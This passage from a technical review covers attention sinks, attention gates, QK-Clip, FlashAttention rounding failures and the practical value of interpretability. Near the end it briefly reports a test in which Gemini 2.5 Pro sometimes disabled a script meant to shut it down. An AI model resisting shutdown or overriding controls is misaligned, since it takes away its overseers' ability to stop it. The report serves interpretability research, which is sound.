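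Lappe and Giese also resolved a disagreement about what high-norm tokens contain, by showing that these tokens differ between images in ways the model can use. Another group had argued that they hold nothing specific to the image, because their vectors are almost identical from one image to the next. The longest register vectors in the largest model do have an average similarity of 0.9989 across images, but a few huge coordinates dominate that figure. For example, the vectors $(1000, 1, 0)$ and $(1000, 0, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.999999, although they differ in both of their last two coordinates. Normalization shrinks the huge coordinates before attention, so the model can use the differences in the others.

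Some of that information concerns colour and brightness. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained networks to rebuild images from the outputs of DINOv2 and DINOv3. The rebuilt images were closer to the originals when the networks received the registers as well as all the patches. Replacing only the registers with those from a recoloured copy of the image shifted the rebuilt image towards the new colours. Dropping the registers at the output, as Darcet and colleagues do, therefore discards information that is useful for reconstruction. The registers seem redundant for classification, since Baxevanakis and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding them to the class token and the average patch.

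*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that registers represent objects and high-norm patches represent texture. The evidence is weak, because the study used the smallest DINOv2 model and defined high-norm patches as the 2.37 percent with the largest norms. Neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found true outliers in that model, so these were probably ordinary patches. The registers did matter, however. Replacing one of the four with its average changed the patch representations very little, but replacing a second reduced their similarity to the originals by about half.

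## Changing attention so that sinks are not needed

Registers give a vision model spare tokens. Several language model developers have instead changed the attention formula so that a head doesn't need a sink in order to add almost nothing to the residual stream.

Suppose a head can attend to 100 tokens, none of them useful. All of them have the same value vector $v$ and the same score $s$. Ordinary softmax gives each token a weight of 0.01, so the head outputs $v$, however low $s$ is. Each of the changes below lets the same head output a small fraction of $v$ or zero.

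### An extra term in the softmax denominator

The simplest change adds 1 to the denominator. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that position $i$ gives to token $j$, the weight becomes

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Xiao and colleagues credit the formula to Miller, who proposed it in 2023. With this formula, the weights add up to less than 1. In the example, a score of −8 for every token reduces the output to 3.2 percent of $v$.

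Kaul and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters that differed only in this formula. The first token's share of attention fell from 46 to 4 percent, and the models performed equally well. But the model that Xiao and colleagues trained with the same formula still depended on its first tokens. One possible reason is that a head's output is close to zero only when every score is far below zero, and the scores must be lower still in a longer text.

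A learned number avoids this. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has its own constant in the denominator, which takes the place of the 1. With $b$ as the learned number, the formula is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

If a head with $b = 8$ leaves all 100 scores at 0, it outputs only 3.2 percent of $v$. But $b$ is the same for every text, so its effect weakens as the number of tokens grows. With 10,000 tokens at a score of 0, the head would output 77 percent of $v$. Half of the layers in gpt-oss attend only to the latest 128 tokens, so the output there stays near 4 percent of $v$. $b$ is probably also most useful in these layers, because they soon can't attend to the first token of the text.

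OpenAI likens the term to Miller's formula and to attention sinks, but doesn't report what happens without it. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tests a 32-billion-parameter model with and without the term. With full attention in every layer, the model scored 57.3 on the knowledge test MMLU. Replacing some of the full-attention layers with 128-token windows lowered the score to 54.9, and adding the learned term raised it to 58.3. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the windowed model scored 36.9 with or without the term. Xiaomi didn't compare attention to the first token, and left the version without the term out of its long-text tests.

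### Clipped softmax and an early gate

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, started from the practical problem of rounding activations to 8 bits. In two late layers of BERT, more than 97 percent of the outliers occurred at sentence separators, full stops and commas. The attention head they examined used these tokens as sinks. The researchers proposed the following explanation of how such a sink produces outliers:

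1. The weights of all the other tokens come close to zero only if the scores are far apart.
2. Normalization shrinks large values before attention, so the previous layer's MLP has to produce even larger ones to separate the scores that much.
3. Softmax never reaches exactly zero, so training keeps enlarging the outliers.

They tried two ways to break this chain. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

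$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(s_i)_j + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \gamma \le 0,\; \zeta \ge 1.$$

With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. All 100 weights in the example are 0.01, so the head outputs zero. With only four tokens, each weight would be 0.25 and would barely change, so $\gamma$ must be chosen for the text length. In a small BERT model, values between $-2/T$ and $-4/T$ worked for training lengths $T$ from 32 to 256 tokens.

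The other change leaves softmax alone and multiplies the head's result $r_i$ by a gate:

$$r_i' = \sigma\big(g(x_i)\big)\, r_i, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $g$ is a small learned function of the head's input at the current position. If it returns −3.4, the gate is 0.032 and the head outputs 3.2 percent of $v$. The softmax weights still add up to 1, but when the gate is close to 0, it hardly matters which tokens receive them.

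The table shows results for BERT, for a small OPT model that predicts the next token, and for a vision transformer (ViT).

| Model | Change | Original quality | Kurtosis | Quality in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | Perplexity 4.49 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 80 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gate | 4.45 | 201 | 4.65 |
| OPT | None | Perplexity 15.84 | 1,778 | 21.18 |
| OPT | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 19,728 | 37.20 |
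| OPT | Gate | 15.55 | 18.9 | 16.02 |
| ViT | None | Accuracy 80.75% | 1,018 | 69.24% |
| ViT | Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 22.9 | 79.77% |
| ViT | Gate | 81.01% | 19.9 | 79.82% |

Clipped softmax made OPT worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. The gate worked in all three models, but it was only a partial fix in the largest model they tested, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Rounding raised that model's perplexity from 12.21 to 29.95 with the gate, and from 12.13 to 989.6 without it.

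### The Qwen team's experiments

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested gating at a larger scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They compared more than 30 variants, mainly in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active for each token. They trained each version on 400 billion tokens.

They put gates at five places: on the queries, on the keys, on the values, on each head's result, and after the output matrix that follows. The best place was the head's result, as in the earlier work:

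$$r_i' = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot r_i.$$

Each head applies its own matrix $W_g$ to the whole normalized residual stream at the current position to compute a separate gate value for every coordinate of the result. In the table, the largest activation is an average over the layers.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
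| On each head's result | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| The same, with one number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| The same gate values for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Fixed after training, whatever the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |

To remove the sink, a gate has to depend on the current position, differ between heads and be able to close. A fixed gate can't switch a head off at some positions and leave it on at others, so the head still needs a sink. A gate on the value vectors varies with the input, but it depends on the token that the head reads from rather than the current position, and it left 29.7 percent of attention on the first token. In the best model, the gate's average value was 0.116, so it was nearly closed most of the time.

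The value gate also reduced the largest activation to 125 while much of the sink remained. This is further evidence that sinks don't require massive activations.

Most of the improvement in perplexity doesn't seem to come from removing sinks. Sharing the gate values between heads left a large sink, yet achieved about 85 percent of the best gate's improvement. Qiu and colleagues also attribute the gain to having a non-linear step between the matrix that computes the values and the output matrix. Without one, the two act like a single matrix of limited rank, which restricts what the head can compute. Just normalizing each head's result between these matrices lowered perplexity to 5.847, whereas a gate after the output matrix barely helped (6.017).

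The extra weights don't explain the gain either. The best gate adds 201 million weights, and using the same number for more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The version with one gate value per head adds just 1.6 million. On GSM8K, though, sharing gate values across heads raised the score only from 52.92 to 53.15, compared with 55.27 for the best gate, so separate control of each head may matter more for some tasks.

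### Training stability and longer texts

Gated models also train more stably at high learning rates. The Qwen team trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195 without a gate, but only from 7.288 to 7.325 with one. When trained on a trillion tokens at the higher rate, the ungated model failed to converge, while the gated one reached a perplexity of 7.078.

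Adding extra normalization to each layer's outputs also rescued the shorter run, at a perplexity of 7.407. Both fixes limit very large activations, which Qiu and colleagues suspect cause harmful rounding errors in BF16, though they didn't test this separately.

To test the models on long texts, the researchers took versions trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then extended the models' context length to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which rescales the position encoding. The scores are from RULER, a set of long-text tasks.

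| Model | 32,000 tokens, before YaRN | 32,000 tokens, after YaRN | 128,000 tokens, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 79.50 | 37.94 | 31.65 |
| Gate | 79.77 | 72.88 | 58.82 |

Before the extension, the two models performed almost equally well, so a sink does little harm at lengths the model was trained on. The large gap at 128,000 tokens reflects how well each model handles the rescaling. Qiu and colleagues suggest a sink depends on finely adjusted attention scores, which YaRN disrupts, but they have no theory of how this happens.

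### An explanation through gradients

The gate acts after the large activations have formed in early layers, so it isn't obvious why it should make them smaller. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, look for the answer in training. If $\delta_t$ is the gradient at a head's gated result at position $t$ and $g_t$ is the gate there, the gradient for the first token's value vector is

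$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_1} = \sum_{t} A_{t1}\,(g_t \odot \delta_t).$$

Every position that attends to the first token contributes to this sum. If 1,000 positions each give it half of their attention, the weights add up to 500. A gate of 0.1 at every position reduces this to 50, even if the attention weights stay the same. Yihong Chen and Quanming Yao had earlier proposed that the concentrated gradient drives the growth of massive activations.

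Kim and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model with and without the gate. With the gate, attention to the first token fell from 8.4 to 1.3 percent. The gradient for that token's value vector fell from 25.4 to 5.7 times the average for other tokens, and the largest activation fell from 320 to 67. Since all three fell together, the comparison doesn't show which caused which.

A second test, in a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters, held the attention weights and the incoming gradients fixed and recomputed the first token's gradient as if the gate were fully open. The actual gradient was far smaller than the recomputed one in every layer, so the gate does weaken the gradient directly, as the formula implies. It is still unknown whether the weaker gradient is what prevents massive activations. Reducing only that gradient while training a model without a gate would test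 this.

### Released models and the reasons for adoption

Released models now use both the learned term and the gate.

| Model | Change | Where |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Learned term in the denominator | Every attention head |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Learned term in the denominator | A model with windows in 39 of 48 layers |
| Qwen3-Next | Gate on the attention output | Not specified by Kim and colleagues |
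| Qwen3.5 | Gate on the attention output | The quarter of layers with full attention |
| Kimi K3 | Gate on the attention output | The 24 of 93 layers with full attention |

The entry for Qwen3.5 comes from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training methods. The entry for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from Rizwan and colleagues. In both models, the remaining layers use linear attention.

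OpenAI compares the attention design in gpt-oss to attention sinks, which suggests that research on sinks influenced it, though the company doesn't explain the decision. Xiaomi copied the design from gpt-oss and justifies it by benchmark scores, while describing the theory of sinks as unsettled.

The Qwen team arrived at the gate while testing an existing design that chooses between several attention experts. Much of the design's improvement remained with only one expert, which left a gate but nothing to choose between. The team then searched for the best gate by perplexity and benchmark scores, and examined sinks to explain the result. The gate lowered perplexity and made training more stable, which would have justified adopting it regardless of its effect on sinks.

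Bondarenko and colleagues had nevertheless arrived at nearly the same gate two years earlier by studying attention heads. They had shown that it helped with quantization, but not in large language models, and they were cautious about its small gains in ordinary performance. Developers probably needed the evidence from larger models. Some later users do give sinks as their reason for using the gate. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) adds it to reduce sinks, and *What Broke & Why* argues that a model with few full-attention layers shouldn't waste them on the first token.

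### What is untested at current sizes and lengths

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts a million tokens, while the Qwen experiments stopped at 15 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the Kimi K3 report gives benchmark scores at a million tokens but doesn't measure attention to the first token, so nobody has shown that the gate still removes sinks at that length.

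They also tried the gate in their own million-parameter models. It lowered the first token's average share of attention from 31.6 to 26.1 percent, a drop much smaller than the spread among the three ungated runs, which ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 percent. The average gate value was 0.686, so the gates were still mostly open after 1,500 training steps. For a future test of Kimi K3's released weights, Rizwan and colleagues have committed in advance to counting the sink as removed only if the first token gets less than 5 percent of attention at every length.

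A model that puts little attention on the first token could still have a sink elsewhere. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gating eliminated the sinks that let a head do nothing but increased those that send shared information to many positions. Adding a separate pathway for this information reduced the second kind, and combining the pathway with gating gave the best results on tasks that need accurate patch vectors. Gated language models may have developed similar sinks at positions other than the first token.

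## Training failures traced to attention scores and rounding errors

Attention can also go wrong during training, sometimes badly enough to ruin the run. The usual sign is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss from which the model may not recover. Developers often return to an earlier saved copy and skip some data, which doesn't address the cause. In several cases, measurements inside the model have identified the cause.

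### Attention scores that keep growing

Attention scores are scaled dot products, so if a head's queries and keys double in length, its scores quadruple. Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 1, which become weights of 73 and 27 percent. If its queries and keys become ten times longer, the scores become 200 and 100, and the first token gets practically all the weight. Small changes to the scores then hardly change the weights, so the gradient is too small to correct the head much.

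Dehghani and colleagues ran into this problem while training a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced it in much smaller language models by raising the learning rate. They found that the attention scores grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. The scores also grew with a form of attention that doesn't use softmax.

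The remedy that Dehghani and colleagues proposed, query-key normalization, applies LayerNorm to each query and key before the dot product. Apart from the learned gains, this gives both vectors a length of $\sqrt{d_k}$, so

$$|s_{ij}| \le \frac{\sqrt{d_k}\,\sqrt{d_k}}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \sqrt{d_k},$$

or about 11 for heads with 128 dimensions. With it, Wortsman and colleagues could train a model with 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3. Without it, larger models diverged at lower learning rates than smaller ones.

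They also predicted a failure. Every run whose largest attention score exceeded 10,000 had diverged, and a curve fitted to smaller models suggested that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that value at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model, and it diverged. To check that large scores alone do harm, they forced the scores in a model with 10 million parameters to chosen sizes. The loss began to worsen at around 1,000. At 10,000, it was worse than that of a model with no attention or MLP layers.

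*CLiS* (2026) presents a faster way to compute attention and notes that Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have query-key normalization built in. It also reports training Llama-3.1-8B from random weights without the normalization. By step 40, the attention scores had outgrown the range that the method could handle.

### Kimi K2 and QK-Clip

Moonshot AI couldn't use this remedy for Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, because its attention design never computes the full keys when the model is in use. Moonshot trained the model with Muon, which can help against outliers but made exploding scores more frequent than AdamW did. In a trial run with 53 billion parameters, the largest score quickly passed 1,000. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) offers a hypothesis. Muon's updates are equally strong in all directions, so they may be more likely to reinforce the directions in which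 a weight matrix is already strong. The score multiplies the query and key matrices together, which compounds the growth.

Only a few heads had exploding scores, so the team corrected heads individually. The method, QK-Clip, records the largest score $S^h_{\max}$ that each head $h$ produces in a batch. If it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the training program shrinks that head's query and key weights after the optimizer's update:

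$$\gamma_h = \frac{\tau}{S^h_{\max}}, \qquad W_q^h \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\;W_q^h, \qquad W_k^h \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\;W_k^h.$$

Moonshot set $\tau$ to 100. If a head's largest score is 400, $\gamma_h$ is 0.25, and the program halves both matrices. The same input would then produce a score of 100. (One part of Kimi K2's keys, which encodes position, is common to all heads. The program leaves it alone and multiplies the matching part of the query weights by $\gamma_h$ instead.)

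Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. In the first 70,000 steps, about 500 of its 3,904 attention heads (12.7 percent) exceeded the QK-Clip threshold at least once. After that, none did, so QK-Clip had no further effect. In a smaller model, even a threshold of 30 hardly changed the loss.

Moonshot didn't train a second Kimi K2 without QK-Clip, so the model's stable training may not be due to the method alone. QK-Clip also doesn't prevent every failure. In *Musec* (2026), a small model trained with Muon diverged at the highest learning rate tested, with or without QK-Clip. But *DriveZero* (2026) reports that QK-Clip, with a threshold of 1,000, prevented loss spikes in a model for self-driving cars. QK-Clip kept the largest attention score at 995, compared with 5,125 under query-key normalization, whose learned gains can let scores grow again. The model trained with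 QK-Clip also lost less accuracy when converted to a 16-bit format.

Ordinary monitoring was enough for Kimi K2. One number per attention head showed which heads had problems and how much to shrink their weights.

### Tracing a FlashAttention failure to rounding

For more than two years, people had reported that GPT-2 models trained in BF16 with FlashAttention could run normally for several thousand steps before the loss exploded. FlashAttention is a widely used program that computes attention in blocks, so it never has to store the full table of attention weights. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) reproduced the failure in a 12-layer model and replayed the same training data in the same order for each test.

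Part of the trouble lay in a shortcut that FlashAttention uses to compute gradients. Let $p_j$ be one query's attention weights, $o = \sum_j p_j v_j$ the head's output, and $u$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $o$. The gradients for the scores and the query are

$$g_j = p_j\,(u \cdot v_j - \delta), \qquad \delta = u \cdot o, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_j g_j\, k_j.$$

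Qiu and Yao narrowed down the cause by changing one part of the computation at a time:

1. They turned off the processing in blocks, and training still failed.
2. They measured how strongly each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and found an abnormal increase in the attention of layer 2. Using FlashAttention only in that layer reproduced the failure. Using standard attention only there prevented it.
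3. They computed $\delta$ with a different but mathematically equivalent formula, which also prevented the failure. So did computing $o$ in FP32.
4. They found six heads in the layer with unusually strong query matrices. Computing $o$ in FP32 for those six alone was enough.

These swaps are strong evidence, because each changes one suspected cause and leaves the rest of the training run alone. They show that small errors in $o$ make $\delta$ wrong, but not why such small errors matter. If $\delta$ is too large by $e_t$ at position $t$, the error in the gradient of the query weights is

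$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_t e_t\, \bar k_t\, x_t^\top,$$

where $\bar k_t$ is the average key, weighted by attention, and $x_t$ is the layer's input. Each product $\bar k_t x_t^\top$ is a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind. Qiu and Yao found that these matrices looked much alike across tokens and training steps. The errors therefore pushed the weights along nearly the same direction each time, and could cancel only if $e_t$ was positive about as often as negative. But in the hundred steps they examined before the explosion, its sum was consistently positive.

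### How rounding can push one way

The bias came from the softmax. To avoid huge numbers, FlashAttention subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, so the highest-scoring token gets $e^0 = 1$. It divides by the sum of the exponentials only at the end. If two tokens tie for the highest score, both get exactly 1, and their values are added to the output unchanged. In the coordinates that caused trouble, most of these values were negative.

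BF16 numbers are 0.03125 apart between 4 and 8, and 0.015625 apart between 2 and 4. As a toy example, suppose two tied tokens have values between −2 and −3, and all the other tokens together contribute −0.0009.

| Values of the tied tokens | Exact sum with the remainder | Stored in BF16 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.34375 and −2.359375 | −4.704025 | −4.71875 | −0.0147 |
| −2.34375 and −2.34375 | −4.6884 | −4.6875 | +0.0009 |

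In the first row, the two values add up to a number exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers, and the small negative remainder makes the sum round down. In the second row, the two values add up to a BF16 number, so rounding removes only the remainder. If both cases are equally common, the errors of 1,000 such sums add up to about −6.9. If the remainder were positive as often as negative, the errors would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.3 in either direction.

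The gradient $u$ was also negative in the same coordinates. A negative error in $o$ multiplied by a negative gradient makes $\delta$ too large, which is the bias Qiu and Yao had measured.

Their repair changes the number subtracted when the highest score occurs more than once. If that score is positive, the repair subtracts a multiple of it, usually double. If it is negative, the repair subtracts nothing. For scores of 3, 3 and 1, the usual method subtracts 3 and exponentiates the results to get 1, 1 and 0.135. The new method subtracts 6 and gets 0.050, 0.050 and 0.007. Dividing by the total gives weights of about 47, 47 and 6 percent in both cases, but none of the new method's intermediate values is exactly 1.

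With this change, a small GPT-2 model trained stably for 600,000 steps with either AdamW or Muon, and a medium-sized one for 100,000 steps with AdamW. Qiu and Yao note that attention sinks make the problem more likely because high scores on the sink produce more weights of exactly 1. They also suggest that query-key normalization and attention gates (which made training more stable in the Qwen experiments) help by breaking up the similar error matrices, but they did not test this.

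### A wrong gradient in a stable run

The repair did not work for a failure that Chen, Dong and colleagues reported in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026). They trained a model with 450 million parameters using FlashAttention-3, a later version. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient norm, the overall length of the gradient, grew a thousandfold, and the final loss was 0.2 higher than with FP32 attention.

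Only layers 5 and 11 of 24 had extreme scores. The researchers took a saved copy of the model and, without changing its outputs, recomputed the attention gradients of only these two layers in FP32. The gradient norm fell by more than a factor of 100, so almost all of the gradient had been numerical error.

Part of the error came from a known flaw that made $o$ inaccurate. Correcting the flaw stopped the blow-up. But in samples from the two layers, the error in the query gradient was still typically 219 percent of the gradient's size.

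The remaining error violates a simple rule. The weights $p_j$ add up to 1, so the score gradients must cancel:

$$\sum_j g_j = \sum_j p_j\,(u \cdot v_j) - \delta = 0.$$

Adding the same vector to every key therefore can't change the query gradient. But FlashAttention-3 rounds each $g_j$ to BF16, which leaves a small sum $\rho$ and adds $\rho\,\bar k/\sqrt{d_k}$ to the query gradient. Junlin Chen and colleagues give an example with four keys whose first coordinate is always 65,536. The score gradients are $1 + 3/1024$, $-1$, $-3/1024$ and $0$. BF16 rounds the first to 1, so $\rho = -3/1024$. With $d_k = 64$, the first coordinate of the query gradient becomes

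$$\frac{1}{8} \times \left(-\frac{3}{1024}\right) \times 65{,}536 = -24,$$

although the correct value is 0.

Their method, GProj, measures $\rho$ and subtracts it, distributing the subtraction across the tokens in proportion to their attention weights. It reduced the typical error in the query gradient from 219 to 0.34 percent, lengthened training steps by 4.7 percent, and matched the final loss of FP32 attention. Training with the published code for Qiu and Yao's softmax change stalled at a loss of about 2.3 because some numbers became too small for the code to handle.

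The comparison also suggests that large scores may not be the root cause. Typical scores in the two layers reached about 39,000 and 49,000 when the known flaw was corrected but the rounding remained, while they stayed below 10 with GProj, which changes only the gradients. Rounding errors can therefore cause the growth in scores, and larger keys then make the errors worse. The researchers trained only one model size with one random seed, and it's unknown whether rounding contributed to the exploding scores in Moonshot's trial run.

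### Rounding in the output layer

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, studied training runs that seem healthy for a long time and then fail permanently. Adam also contributes to these failures. The gradients for the output embeddings sum to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the average embedding. Adam rescales the update for each weight separately, so the average can drift, which shifts all the logits together.

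Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them is harmless in exact arithmetic. In BF16, however, logits of 1,000 and 1,001 both round to 1,000, so their probabilities change from 27 and 73 percent to 50 percent each.

Zaiqian Chen and colleagues varied only the precision of the output layer in models with 28 million parameters. Runs that used BF16 for everything in that layer failed first. Runs that kept an FP32 copy of the weights but computed in BF16 failed later, and runs in FP32 remained stable with all five random seeds. Three remedies that needed fewer computing resources than FP32 also worked and kept the rounding error small: penalizing large logits, subtracting the average embedding after each step, and replacing Adam in the output layer with gradient descent with momentum. The experiments used unusually high learning rates and no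 weight decay, so they may not represent failures in large models.

### What ordinary monitoring misses

The cause of most loss spikes in large training runs is still unclear. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including growing attention scores, Adam's updates and steep regions of the loss, and leaves the question open.

Developers routinely watch the gradient norm, but how well it predicts loss spikes varies. It grew before the loss spiked in nearly all the 8-bit runs described in the Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*. But *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models unrelated to Kimi K2, found that it gave little warning of spikes when training a 375-billion-parameter model. More detailed measurements can help. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using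 signals from the optimizer and from individual experts to choose fixes, and reports only one spike in the whole run.

In the FlashAttention-3 run, the attention scores would have given an earlier warning than the gradient norm. After 23.1 billion tokens, the gradient norm was 0.358, almost the same as with FP32 attention, while typical scores in layers 5 and 11 already exceeded 5,000. The developers could have used those scores to decide where to look, but they had to recompute the gradients in higher precision to discover that the software was computing them incorrectly. After they corrected the known flaw, even the gradient norm stayed normal to the end, and the loss was only 0.01 to 0.02 too high.

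## How much credit interpretability deserves for these discoveries

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a trained model computes, usually from its weights and activations. In almost every case so far, someone measured something inside a model. But many of these people were engineers trying to fix a fault, and they often measured something as simple as the largest attention score. How much credit interpretability deserves therefore depends partly on whether the term includes this kind of work.

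| Case | Noticed first | What located the cause | Cause tested by intervention? | Change in a real system | Finders' main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolidGoldMagikarp tokens | Weights | Embeddings, then web searches for the strings | No | ChatGPT apparently patched, reason unknown | Interpretability |
| Under-trained tokens | Weights | Embeddings, counts in training data | Partly, by comparing existing models | Parser error corrected | Engineering |
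| Tokenizer mismatches | Tokenizer output | Comparing two versions of a tokenizer | Yes | Gemma and StableLM 2 corrected | Engineering |
| Repeated data | Behaviour | Loss, induction-head scores | Repetition yes, heads no | None traceable | Interpretability |
| Claude's foreign-language replies | Behaviour | Activations turned into text, then the data | No | None reported | Interpretability |
| Claude's answer thrashing | Behaviour | Wrong label, already suspected | No | None reported | Interpretability |
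| Outlier dimensions | Weights | Sizes of coordinates, random rotations | Yes | 8-bit method that spares the outliers | Both |
| Attention sinks | Behaviour | Attention maps | Yes | StreamingLLM in Nvidia's and Hugging Face's software | Engineering |
| Massive activations | Activations | Individual neurons | Yes | None traceable | Interpretability |
| Spots in vision models | Behaviour | Lengths of patch vectors, probes | Yes | Registers in DINOv2 and DINOv3 | Both |
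| Attention gates | Behaviour | Heads that use punctuation as a sink | Yes | Gates in Qwen and Kimi models | Engineering |
| Exploding attention scores | Behaviour | Largest score of each head | Yes, in small models | QK-Clip in Kimi K2 | Engineering |
| FlashAttention rounding | Behaviour | Higher precision in one part at a time | Yes | None traceable | Engineering |

In eight of the thirteen cases, researchers first noticed poor output, a higher loss or damage from rounding, and looking inside the model then helped to explain the problem. They first noticed glitch tokens, outlier dimensions and massive activations as unusual values in the weights or activations.

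The last column is partly a matter of judgement, because the same people often do both kinds of work. The discovery of the SolidGoldMagikarp tokens clearly belongs to interpretability. Jessica Rumbelow, who helped discover them, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the branch of interpretability that studies models' internal mechanisms. Its other authors include Neel Nanda, Jack Lindsey and Stephen Casper, who disagree about how useful that research has been.

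### What a case has to show

A case is good evidence for interpretability's practical value if it meets four criteria:

- The inspection contributed something to the diagnosis that a simpler check would probably have missed.
- Someone confirmed the diagnosis, ideally by changing only the suspected cause.
- Developers changed a real system because of it.
- The change helped, according to a measure that doesn't depend on the explanation being right.

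Finding answer thrashing, repeated data and the tokenizer mismatches didn't require inspecting model internals, because simpler checks were enough. Claude's foreign-language replies are harder to judge, because a simpler search of the data might have worked too.

Trying a simpler check before examining a model's internals can save a lot of work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw, without needing its activations, that it was trying to finish a set of maths problems and obey the shutdown order at once. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

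Confirmation matters because a search through many internal measurements will usually turn up something. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotional scenes, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of comparisons. If 20 independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

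$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Méloux and colleagues say interpretability has the same problem, since methods from probes to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives, as some of the teams in the table did. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed random coordinates as well as the outliers, and Jiang and colleagues moved the activations of random neurons as well as those of the register neurons.

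Even a confirmed interpretability finding may not be the reason for a later change in model architecture. Bondarenko and colleagues designed an attention gate after studying attention heads, but the Qwen team reached nearly the same design by comparing benchmark scores.

Engineers can also fix a problem before interpretability research explains it. Early researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes this to problems in the architecture. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. With later architectural improvements, and no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata's diagnosis comes from studying neurons and circuits, but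 engineers had already made the improvements to help deep layers learn.

Evidence that the change helped is missing more often than one would expect, as with the tokenizer fixes and QK-Clip.

### How the definition changes the count

Interpretability can be defined broadly, as any examination of weights or activations, or narrowly, as only work on circuits (heads or neurons that carry out a step together) and on learned features, such as those an SAE finds.

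| Definition | Cases that meet all four criteria | Cases that come close |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Attention sinks, vision registers, outlier dimensions, attention scores in Kimi K2 | Attention gates, FlashAttention rounding, under-trained tokens |
| Narrow | None | Claude's foreign-language replies, massive activations |

The broad count falls from four to three if Kimi K2 qualifies only with a comparison run without QK-Clip. Outlier dimensions count because of the 8-bit method, which only required knowing where the outliers were. The later research that traced the outliers to the Adam optimizer would not qualify by itself, because its training recipes were tested only in research models.

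All four successes relied on simple measurements, such as averaged attention maps and vector lengths. More detailed work on neurons often came later, as with the spots in vision models.

Under the narrow definition, the foreign-language replies would probably qualify if Anthropic reported that removing the faulty examples stopped the language switching. Massive activations meet every requirement except practical application, because the one-neuron correction to Llama-2-7B is still an experiment.

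The appropriate definition depends on the claim. The broad count is good evidence that developers should measure what happens inside their models, but it is weak evidence for funding research on circuits, because someone could accept every success in the table and still doubt that such research produces useful results.

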